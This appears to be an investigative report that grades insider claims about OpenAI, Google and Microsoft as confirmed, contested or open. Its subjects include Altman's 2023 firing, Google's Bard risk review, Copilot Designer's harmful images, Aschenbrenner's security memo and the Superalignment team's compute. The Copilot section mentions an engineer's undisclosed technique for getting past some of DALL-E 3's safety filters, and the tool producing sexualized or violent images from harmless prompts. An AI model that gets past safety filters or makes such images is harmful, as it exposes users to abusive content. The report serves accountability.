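Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). He attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" and criticized how the directors had handled his removal, which he called an "incredible betrayal". He also described himself as an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

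Molo then said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and insisted that the cause was miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Altman's sworn denial of deceit leaves his intent in dispute, since several witnesses inferred deceit from a pattern and no published document shows what he was thinking. The denial does much less to answer the particular claims, because he disagreed with an overall judgment of his character and gave no competing account of the conversation with Murati. This is partly the fault of Molo's question, which made a broad denial easy by asking whether Altman agreed with other people's assessments of him. It would have been much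 harder to answer in general terms if Molo had asked, "What did Kwon tell you about GPT-4 Turbo, and when?"

Altman's defenders can also point to an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which a special committee of the new board hired after his return to investigate the firing. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also faulted the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

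Witnesses with no wish to make Altman look good agree with parts of this. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". Murati said the directors had not followed a trustworthy process, and she pressed them for a fuller justification. She wanted Altman to remain chief executive, even though she thought he had misled her.

The review is good evidence against the theory that Q* caused the firing. It is less conclusive on the other claims than OpenAI's summary might suggest. WilmerHale asked why the directors had acted and whether Altman's conduct required his removal. Both of its findings could be correct even if Altman misreported a legal opinion to Murati and kept the outside directors uninformed about ChatGPT. Toner and McCauley also describe what happened as roughly "a breakdown in trust", but they disagree with Altman about who caused it.

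OpenAI also released only a summary, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers looked into the GPT-4 Turbo episode or what Kwon told them about it. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath, because in her view the firm had not told the public what really happened. The committee that oversaw the review was also in an awkward position, because it came from the new board, and Altman testified that one of his conditions for returning was a new board that "would work with me". Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the committee's two members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. WilmerHale had interviewed him, but he felt too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

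### What the witnesses stood to gain

Nearly everyone who testified had a reason to prefer one version of events. Zilis' ties to Musk are the most obvious. She works for his company Neuralink, is the mother of four of his children, and shared his lawyers. Some of her answers in court differed from those in her deposition, and OpenAI's lawyer remarked that her "long-lost memories" had come back. But she had voted for the 2023 Microsoft deal that Musk was attacking, and she sent Altman a message of support after his firing. The claim about ChatGPT is confirmed even without her testimony.

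Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and lost their seats when he returned, so both had a decision to defend. Toner also had a more personal quarrel with him. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's, and she says Altman then lied to other directors to push her out. Sutskever, no ally of Altman by that point, thought that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Eddy also brought out Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker once linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. According to Sutskever, Toner was the director most supportive of a merger with Anthropic, which the board briefly discussed on the weekend after the firing. These are reasons to be careful with her opinion of Altman, but they have little bearing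 on whether she learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and her account of that has not changed since 2024.

Murati's restraint is a good reason to believe the rest of her testimony. She complained only about management, and she testified that she sent the model through review, which undercuts the most serious version of the charge. She now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and might profit from damage to OpenAI, but a witness trying to cause damage would be unlikely to testify this way.

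Sutskever had conflicting interests. He founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and had wanted Altman gone for a long time. But he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and he said in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, so criticizing Altman went against his financial interest. Altman was a defendant with his position and reputation at stake. Kwon could say what the lawyers actually advised about GPT-4 Turbo, but he is still a senior executive at OpenAI and would be testifying about his own boss.

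## 2023 to 2024: Overruled warnings, weak security and exit contracts

Toner, McCauley and Murati held senior positions at OpenAI and eventually testified under oath in a lawsuit. Most insiders who raise concerns are less senior and never testify. Between March 2023 and May 2024, staff at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made claims that outsiders had to check by repeating a test, learning of a security incident or obtaining a document.

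| Part | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google: a manager changed her reviewers' risk evaluation of the Bard chatbot | Confirmed | Her own reply to reporters |
| She removed their advice to block its release | Contested | Unnamed sources, and a reply that stops short of admitting it |
| She played down the risks | Contested | She says she added risks |
| She overruled the reviewers | Contested | She says senior leaders decided |
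| Microsoft: Copilot Designer made harmful pictures from harmless prompts | Confirmed | Reporters reproduced the problem |
| Microsoft kept it available after Shane Jones asked for its withdrawal | Confirmed | His letters, and the product's continued availability |
| Jones' technique got past safety filters | Contested | Microsoft and OpenAI deny it |
| Microsoft's lawyers had him delete a public letter | Contested | His unsworn account only |
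| OpenAI: security was too weak to stop foreign spies | Contested | A known intrusion supports only part of this |
| A security memo was a major reason for Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal | Contested | OpenAI denies it |
| Leavers risked losing equity if they would not promise to stay uncritical | Confirmed | Company documents and Altman's admission |
| Altman knew about that threat | Contested | He denies it, but signed related papers |

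### Google's risk review of Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Jen Gennai ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's published AI principles. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today, reports that two of her reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that March recommending that Google block the release. Two people familiar with the process said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports more briefly, also citing unnamed people, that Gennai overruled an evaluation that said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. The two news organizations may have spoken to the same people.

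Gennai told the Times that the launch was only an experiment, so it was not her reviewers' place to recommend for or against it. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't solely hers and that she had passed the expanded analysis to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who "determined it was appropriate to move forward for a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that it had made Bard a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

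Gennai's replies confirm that she changed the evaluation. They come close to confirming that she removed the recommendation, since she explained why it didn't belong there and neither article reports a denial. But she did not explicitly say she had deleted it, so this point remains narrowly contested. The two sides may disagree less about severity than they seem to, because Gennai could have added new risks to the list while rating the existing ones as milder. Google probably still has both versions of the document and could compare them in a few minutes.

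If the senior leaders read a version without the recommendation, they may have approved the launch without knowing that the two people assigned to examine Bard's risks opposed it. Google could answer that the leaders needed a list of risks rather than a vote, and that it was their job to weigh those risks against the benefits. Many companies work this way, and it is reasonable as long as the list is accurate.

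The evidence that the reviewers were working under pressure is stronger. After ChatGPT's release, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met the executives who reviewed advanced technology. The Times obtained a recording in which Gennai described that meeting to her staff. She said Walker called AI releases "the company priority", asked for concerns and added, "Let's get in line." The recording proves what Gennai told her staff, but it is only second-hand evidence of what Walker said. She also said that some executives had insisted on maintaining safety standards. At another meeting, in December 2022, she suggested that a product might launch with a score of 80 or 85 percent on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, while child safety still required 100 percent.

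None of this shows that Google broke a rule. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside a few sensitive areas. Other employees said Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's flaws if it was labeled an experiment. According to Gennai, that label also meant her reviewers had no say in whether to release the product.

The reviewers had grounds for concern. One employee who tried Bard before launch wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another posted "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch" in an internal group, where nearly 7,000 people saw it. Two weeks after the launch, Prakash (2023) reported in *With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* that a research group had got misinformation out of Bard on eight of ten topics. Some Google staff nevertheless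 thought that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Testing Bard can help settle that disagreement, but it can't show who edited the evaluation.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Five current and former Microsoft employees made a similar complaint to the Times, saying that the company did not consistently enforce its responsible AI policies. Natasha Crampton, the executive in charge of those policies, replied that six years of work on AI ethics had allowed Microsoft to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". The employees were unnamed, and their complaint was hard to check. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, also complained, but he gave his name, published his letters and criticized a product that anyone could try.

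The product was Copilot Designer, which makes pictures from written prompts using OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. Jones did not work on it but tested it on his own initiative. In December 2023, he said he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's protections. By March 2024, his main complaint was that Copilot Designer produced harmful pictures for people who had not asked for any.

#### The disputed technique

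Jones reported the technique to Microsoft on 1 December 2023. His managers told him to file it in the company's internal system for security incidents as well, and he did. By his account, he received a reply the same day saying that the report did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or user accounts and suggesting that he contact OpenAI through its website. It ended, "I am proceeding with case closure." He wrote to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3.

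Microsoft later told GeekWire that it had investigated Jones' report and found that the techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. It said a senior product leader had passed Jones' feedback to OpenAI. OpenAI said it had looked into the report immediately and that the technique "does not bypass our safety systems".

These statements may conflict less than they appear to. Jones wrote that he could get past *some* of the safeguards. OpenAI said it filtered the training data, steered the model away from harmful images, refused prompts that broke its rules and checked each finished picture before showing it. If someone got past one of these safeguards but another stopped them, both accounts could be true. However, Jones said the technique let him create disturbing, violent images, and that OpenAI had still not fixed the problem on 14 December. No outsider has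 reported testing the technique, so the claim remains contested.

In January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Jones called them an example of the abuse he had feared. The news site 404 Media had traced them to a group that used Microsoft Designer among other tools, but Microsoft said it was unclear where the images had come from. Even if Designer had produced them, that would not show that anyone had used Jones' technique.

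#### The pictures

On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. His letter to the board, Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, linked to more than 200 concerning images. The prompt "car accident" alone had sometimes produced a sexualized picture of a woman. Other images showed teenagers with assault rifles, or disturbing imagery associated with the words "pro choice".

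Reporters then tried the tool themselves. CNBC replicated Jones' results, according to GZERO Media. Avram Piltch, in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, entered "Jewish boss" several times and got antisemitic stereotypes, including a man with pointed ears and an evil grin. Piltch's article is an opinion piece, but it is a useful check because he used some of his own prompts, which Jones could not have picked.

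The evidence confirms the claim that the tool sometimes added harmful content to harmless requests, but neither Jones nor the reporters measured how often. Two hundred bad pictures could be a large or tiny share of someone's tests, and people who look for bad results will keep the worst ones.

OpenAI had disclosed part of the problem when it released DALL-E 3 in October 2023. In the system card, a document describing the model's tests and known faults, OpenAI wrote that an early version could produce suggestive images from innocent prompts, especially images of women. Jones cited this as proof that Microsoft knew. The information was public and Microsoft could hardly have missed it, but it concerned an early version of the model.

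Jones also told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the issues (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). If so, Microsoft was wrong to treat the matter as mainly OpenAI's, because Microsoft chose the safeguards around its own product, even though the underlying model was OpenAI's.

#### What Microsoft did about it

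Jones had asked Microsoft several times to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When that failed, he suggested adding warnings for users and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". On 14 February he repeated the request for withdrawal in an internal post that got more than 70,000 views. Microsoft still had the product on the market on 6 March, which confirms that it had not done what he asked but doesn't show who refused or why.

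Microsoft said Jones should have used its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. He replied that he had used them. In his letter to the board, he described the Office of Responsible AI's channel as an email address that forwarded to five employees and gave no tracking number. He wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him that the office did not pass on reports about their products. Microsoft could easily disprove this by producing a log of his reports and what happened to them, but its public replies to him did not describe what the channel had done with them.

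Jones says that Microsoft's legal department also had him delete the LinkedIn letter. He says his manager passed on the demand and promised an explanation, which never came. Microsoft has neither admitted nor denied this in its published statements, so the claim is contested under the grading rules, although nobody has offered a different account. A company may have good reasons to stop an employee from publicizing a security flaw before it is fixed. But Jones did not explain in the letter how the technique worked, and he was asking for action from a board that Microsoft had the right to observe.

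Microsoft changed the tool within days of the March letters. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), it blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "pro life", refused requests for children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that repeated violations could lead to loss of access. The tool still produced violent car crash scenes and images that misused Disney characters. Microsoft said it was always adjusting its filters, and it may have already planned some of these changes. But Jones had complained about the rifle pictures in his February post, and Microsoft acted on them only after the press and a regulator had his letters. Blocking particular phrases also did little for the "car accident" problem, because nobody can list every innocent prompt that might produce a harmful image.

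### Aschenbrenner's memo and the 2023 intrusion

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They relied on one unnamed source and could not establish what the two were accused of leaking.

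Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing key algorithms or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The colleagues and leaders he showed it to mostly found it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. They apparently pressed management about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning for going to them.

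#### The reasons for the dismissal

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's main charge against him was a leak. He had shared a brainstorming document about future safety measures with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice at the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. That date was largely public already, because OpenAI had announced a four-year horizon for its Superalignment team in July 2023. However, a public deadline for a research project differs somewhat from an internal plan based on such AI existing by then.

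He said OpenAI told him the earlier warning was why this was "a firing and not a warning". By his account, the alleged leak prompted the dismissal and the memo made the penalty worse. That is a narrower claim than Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, suggests.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer, and thezvi noted that it had still said nothing over a week after the interview. In July, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

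Her statement contradicts even the narrow version of his claim, unless OpenAI was distinguishing his concerns from the warning about how he had raised them. A company can object when an employee goes around management, but this is harder to justify when the employee goes to the directors, whose job is to oversee management. The written warning and the notes from the dismissal meeting would show whether OpenAI connected the two, but neither is public. Similar questions came up about OpenAI's dismissals in 2026.

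The memo may also have been only one of several things OpenAI held against him. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI accused him of being unforthcoming during its investigation and objected to his discussions of AI policy with outsiders. He had not signed the staff letter that supported Altman in November 2023, and he admitted that he had not always been diplomatic. He also had reasons to present himself as someone punished for his foresight, since the interview came out on the same day as his essays on the future of AI, while he was launching an investment firm. Fortune (2025) later described how he had turned those essays into the thesis for a hedge fund. However, he said he had turned down close to a million dollars in equity rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and he would be less likely to give up that much money to be free to tell a false story.

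#### What the intrusion shows

A month after the interview, The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the article, says the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement, because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

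The details came from two unnamed people. The article includes comments from OpenAI's spokesperson and its head of security, Matt Knight, but doesn't quote either of them disputing the intrusion. Knight said OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

The intrusion makes Aschenbrenner's warning more believable. If a private individual could get at technical discussions, a well-funded intelligence service might have got further. The stolen information also overlaps with the "algorithmic secrets" in his memo. But in the memo he was at least as concerned about the theft of model weights, which the hacker did not reach. The intrusion supports the claim that OpenAI's security had a serious gap, but it does not show that security was "egregiously insufficient" against foreign governments. An outsider would need the memo itself and an audit of the defenses at the time to judge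 that.

It is also unclear whether this was the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times treated it as the same one and wrote that he sent his memo to the board afterwards, which fits his account. But he says he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident, which is hard to reconcile with when he seems to have joined OpenAI. Patel's interview describes him as joining when the Superalignment team had just started, and OpenAI announced that team in July 2023. Fortune refers to his "controversial year" at the company, which would put his arrival around spring 2023. On either timing, he could hardly have written a memo there weeks before a break-in early that year. A footnote to the interview adds that an item previously linked at that point was not the incident he had in mind.

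He may have joined earlier than these accounts imply, or there may have been a second incident that OpenAI has not disclosed. If he wrote the memo after the break-in, he was responding to a known failure rather than predicting one, though he could still have been right about what needed fixing.

The day after the Times report, Fortune (2024) discussed the intrusion alongside a flaw in an OpenAI app that had left users' conversations unencrypted. The flaw, which OpenAI had since patched, concerned users' privacy and has little bearing on whether spies could steal a model.

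We can't tell from the intrusion why OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, since a company can fire a critic of its security for complaining or for an unrelated reason, whether its security is good or poor. The incident therefore settled less than reporters' tests did in Jones' case. The reporters tried the very thing Jones had complained about, whereas the hacker happened to test one part of what worried Aschenbrenner.

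### OpenAI's exit contracts

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman admitted the next day that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it, he had not known about it and he was embarrassed. Vox then published letters in which OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. It also published incorporation papers, signed by Altman, that gave the company power over former employees' holdings. OpenAI removed the provision, told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

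The documents confirmed the threat within days, because the insiders were complaining about the wording of the contracts themselves. Whether Altman knew about it remains contested, since people do sign long legal papers without reading every clause, though a chief executive is responsible for them either way. Nobody has shown that OpenAI took vested equity from anyone. Aschenbrenner's case was different because he left just before his equity was due to vest, and he acknowledged that offering money for silence as part of a severance deal might be more defensible. But the threat probably affected the evidence on every earlier claim about OpenAI, because until May 2024, former employees who had signed could not safely repeat a complaint in public, confirm a colleague's account or explain their silence.

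## 2023 to 2024: The computing power promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to research on controlling AI smarter than people. Ten months later it dissolved the Superalignment team, which it had set up to lead that research. The team's former head said the team had struggled to get compute, and other insiders said its share never came near 20%. OpenAI replied that the promise covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping that promise. Outsiders could check the claims about exit contracts by reading the contracts, but the records that would show whether OpenAI kept this promise are private.

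| Part | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The team was short of compute | Contested | Leike's unsworn word and unnamed sources |
| It received far less than 20% | Contested | Unnamed sources only |
| OpenAI broke the promise | Open | The four years end in July 2027 |
| The shortage worsened after November 2023 | Contested | Unsworn accounts that differ on when it began |
| Better hardware went to products | Contested | OpenAI denies it |
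| About half the staff working on long-term safety left | Contested | One former employee's estimate |

### The wording of the promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the new team on 5 July, with Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, as co-leaders. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

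The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. As the company bought more chips, that amount would become a smaller share of its total compute.

OpenAI also did not give the size of the July 2023 total, or say whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It gave no schedule, so readers could not tell how much of the compute was due each year.

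It is also unclear who was to get the compute. In its opening summary, OpenAI introduced the team and promised the compute "to this effort" in a single sentence, and journalists later described this as a promise to the team. Further down, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute.

Those other teams would still have to be working on superintelligence alignment. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce misuse, bias and disinformation. Readers of the announcement in 2023 would have assumed that compute for those efforts came from a separate budget.

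### What the insiders said

Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike followed on Wednesday, the same week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Leike posted his reasons on X that Friday (CNN, 2024). He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and had reached a breaking point. His team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months, he wrote, and "sometimes we were struggling for compute", but he gave no figures. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is too general to grade.

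Kahn (2024) gave a fuller account four days later in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was extra time on the company's graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. The sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals to the team, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

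In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike was in a good position to know whether his team was short of compute, and he made the complaint under his own name. Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do", conceding that safety needed more work but not mentioning compute. The claim is contested because OpenAI has not admitted the shortage and no document or sworn testimony shows it. The claim is also fairly modest, because researchers at AI companies nearly always want more chips than they have, and a team could be short of compute even if it received everything it had been promised.

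#### The reported 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026, the New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more exact figure. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually got 1 to 2% of the company's compute. Tech Brew summarized the finding, and the blogger Zvi quoted the passage at length in *OpenAI #16*.

These four may include some of Kahn's six, since the team had only about 25 people left when OpenAI broke it up. The figure is still believable because each of the four had worked with the team, the two articles agree although they appeared almost two years apart, and OpenAI is not known to have denied the percentage. But only unnamed people have given the figure, so the claim that the team received far less than 20% is contested. A single quarterly budget from that period could confirm it.

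A researcher on the team also told The New Yorker that most of the team's compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. A researcher would know which machines ran the team's experiments, but not necessarily why OpenAI had assigned them. Old chips can be good enough for experiments on small models, and OpenAI might have had technical reasons for putting its largest models on the newest chips. But if the four sources got their 1 to 2% figure by counting chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower.

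#### Whether the shortage got worse

Five of Kahn's six sources said compute became harder to get after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and he then returned. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, never came back to work. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win an argument over its compute. The sixth source said the shortage was unrelated to those events and had existed since the team began.

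All six could be right that there was a shortage, because it may have existed from the beginning and then grown. Leike's phrase about the past few months fits a late decline in computing power, although he might have been describing the period he remembered best. OpenAI told CNN that it had begun to dissolve the team "in recent weeks", and a company that is closing a team will probably stop giving it more chips. That could explain refusals in the spring of 2024, but not any in December.

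### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Brockman thanked Leike in a joint post and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn understood them to be putting more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to control future ones. OpenAI told CNN that it was moving the team's members into its other research groups to help achieve its superalignment goals. Companies sometimes get more from specialists by spreading them across teams, so this is a reasonable defense of the reorganization, but it doesn't explain what happened to the compute.

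In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter dated 22 July, Brian Schatz and four other senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% "of its computing resources" to AI safety research. They left out the words "to date", so the letter described a much larger promise than the one OpenAI had made. They also asked what steps OpenAI was taking if the answer was yes, and for the actual percentage if it was no.

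OpenAI answered yes within about two weeks. It said it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period". It added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding that commitment. Altman said much the same in a public post. The senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, and OpenAI did not volunteer one.

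OpenAI was right that it had never reserved the compute for a single team, since the 2023 announcement mentioned many teams. But its answer changed the promise in two other ways. It replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", which could include the work on current models that OpenAI had described as separate. It also replaced "the next four years" with "a multi-year period", which has no specific end. The senators' use of "AI safety" in their question may partly explain the first change, but OpenAI introduced the second itself.

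OpenAI does not appear to have published since then how much compute it has counted toward the promise. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported a similar number for the company's new monitoring system in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That figure is the extra compute used to monitor models at work in 2026, and nobody has shown that it is connected to the 2023 promise. Under the wording OpenAI gave the senators, though, the company could argue that monitoring is AI safety and should count.

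### Three schedules

One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year for four years, or 5% every year, or perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. To compare these, let the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 be 100 units a year:

| Schedule | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Total |
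|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Almost everything in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The total in the top row is four times as large as the others because "20% of the compute" can mean two things. OpenAI could set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips for the researchers to use for four years, which comes to 80 units. Or it could give them, in installments, a fifth of the computing that all its 2023 chips can do in one year, which comes to 20 units.

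If only the Superalignment team's compute counts, and Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI missed the schedule of 20 units a year from the beginning.

The schedule of 5 units a year is harder to judge, because The New Yorker's sources gave the team's share of the company's compute, which was growing. The team would have received 5 units only if the total was large enough:

5 ÷ 0.02 = 250

5 ÷ 0.01 = 500

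OpenAI's compute would therefore have had to average between 250 and 500 units a year while the team existed. If it started at 100 units and grew by the same amount each month, it would have had to reach 400 by May 2024 to average 250, or 900 to average 500. Even the lower average would have required OpenAI to quadruple its compute in ten months, which would be very fast. The team therefore probably got less than 5 units, but proving it would require the company's monthly compute totals.

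Under the last schedule, OpenAI had to provide very little computing power before July 2026. A share of 1 to 2% would have been enough for the early years, and nobody can say that OpenAI has broken the promise until the four years end in July 2027.

This schedule fits the research plan in the announcement fairly well. OpenAI intended first to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and only then to "use vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work, so a team that followed this plan would need most of its compute near the end.

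The insiders' accounts make it doubtful that OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. The team asked for more compute and its requests failed, so it evidently had uses for the chips in 2023 and 2024. According to The New Yorker, as quoted by Zvi, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of it later, Murati could have told him to wait. An email recording that exchange would be very damaging to OpenAI, but the public has only the magazine's report.

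#### Why the grade is open

The fuller wording in OpenAI's announcement suggests that it promised the compute to the research problem rather than to the Superalignment team. On that reading, other teams can still use the remaining compute before the deadline, which is seven months away. If the promise was to the team, OpenAI broke it by dissolving the team in 2024, unless it had somehow delivered all the compute in ten months.

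OpenAI could probably meet that deadline with a small share of its planned spending. The New Yorker estimated that the promised compute might be worth more than a billion dollars. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to OpenAI that it had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. A billion dollars is about 0.6% of that yearly average, and even five billion would be only about 3%.

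Even if OpenAI truthfully announced in 2027 that it had kept its promise, the public might therefore learn little. An outsider would need to know OpenAI's total computing power as of July 2023, the amount used in each year and which projects it had counted to check the claim. The list of projects matters most, because OpenAI could hardly fail to keep the promise if it defined AI safety broadly enough.

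Late delivery also would not help the people who relied on the promise. Leike told The New Yorker that the commitment was "a pretty effective retention tool". Some researchers presumably stayed at OpenAI or turned down other jobs because they expected to use the compute for their own experiments. OpenAI could deliver most of that compute in 2027, to a different team, and still meet the terms it published.

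### The researchers who left

Kokotajlo claimed that this work was losing people as well as compute. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 were left. That is a loss of about 47%.

Goldman named ten people who had left: Sutskever, Leike, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, and the researchers Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. If Kokotajlo also counted himself, his former colleague William Saunders and Aschenbrenner, the total is thirteen, which is close to his figure, so his claim about the departures is well supported.

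The starting figure of 30 is less certain because it depends on which jobs count as work on long-term safety. Kokotajlo had left in April, so he must have learned about later changes from others. OpenAI first gave Goldman no comment. A spokesperson then sent much the same statement that OpenAI had given The New York Times in June, when Kokotajlo's claim about India came out. The claim that about half the staff left is contested, mainly because OpenAI could have counted them but gave no headcount in its reply.

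Their reasons for leaving are even harder to establish. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" while OpenAI turned toward products, but he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. That description does not fit Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed. Kokotajlo also said that some members of the old Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

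OpenAI has since given a much larger number for its safety staff. Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, described the company's safety groups at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), they include teams that build guardrails, run the Preparedness Framework, write rules for model behavior and investigate problems. He also said that other teams were doing some of the research that the Superalignment team and Campbell's old group, the AGI readiness team, used to do. This supports OpenAI's position that the work continued, but "some" leaves it unclear how much.

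The figure of 200 does not contradict Kokotajlo, who was counting a much smaller group two years earlier. OpenAI could easily have hired many people to make its current products safer while losing its specialists on superintelligence. Some prominent researchers would not object to that change. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who think the dangers of superhuman AI are exaggerated. But Goldman also points out that researchers working on long-term safety developed some of the best methods for controlling the models people use now, so losing the specialists may have hurt OpenAI's current products too.

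## 2024: The week of safety testing before GPT-4o

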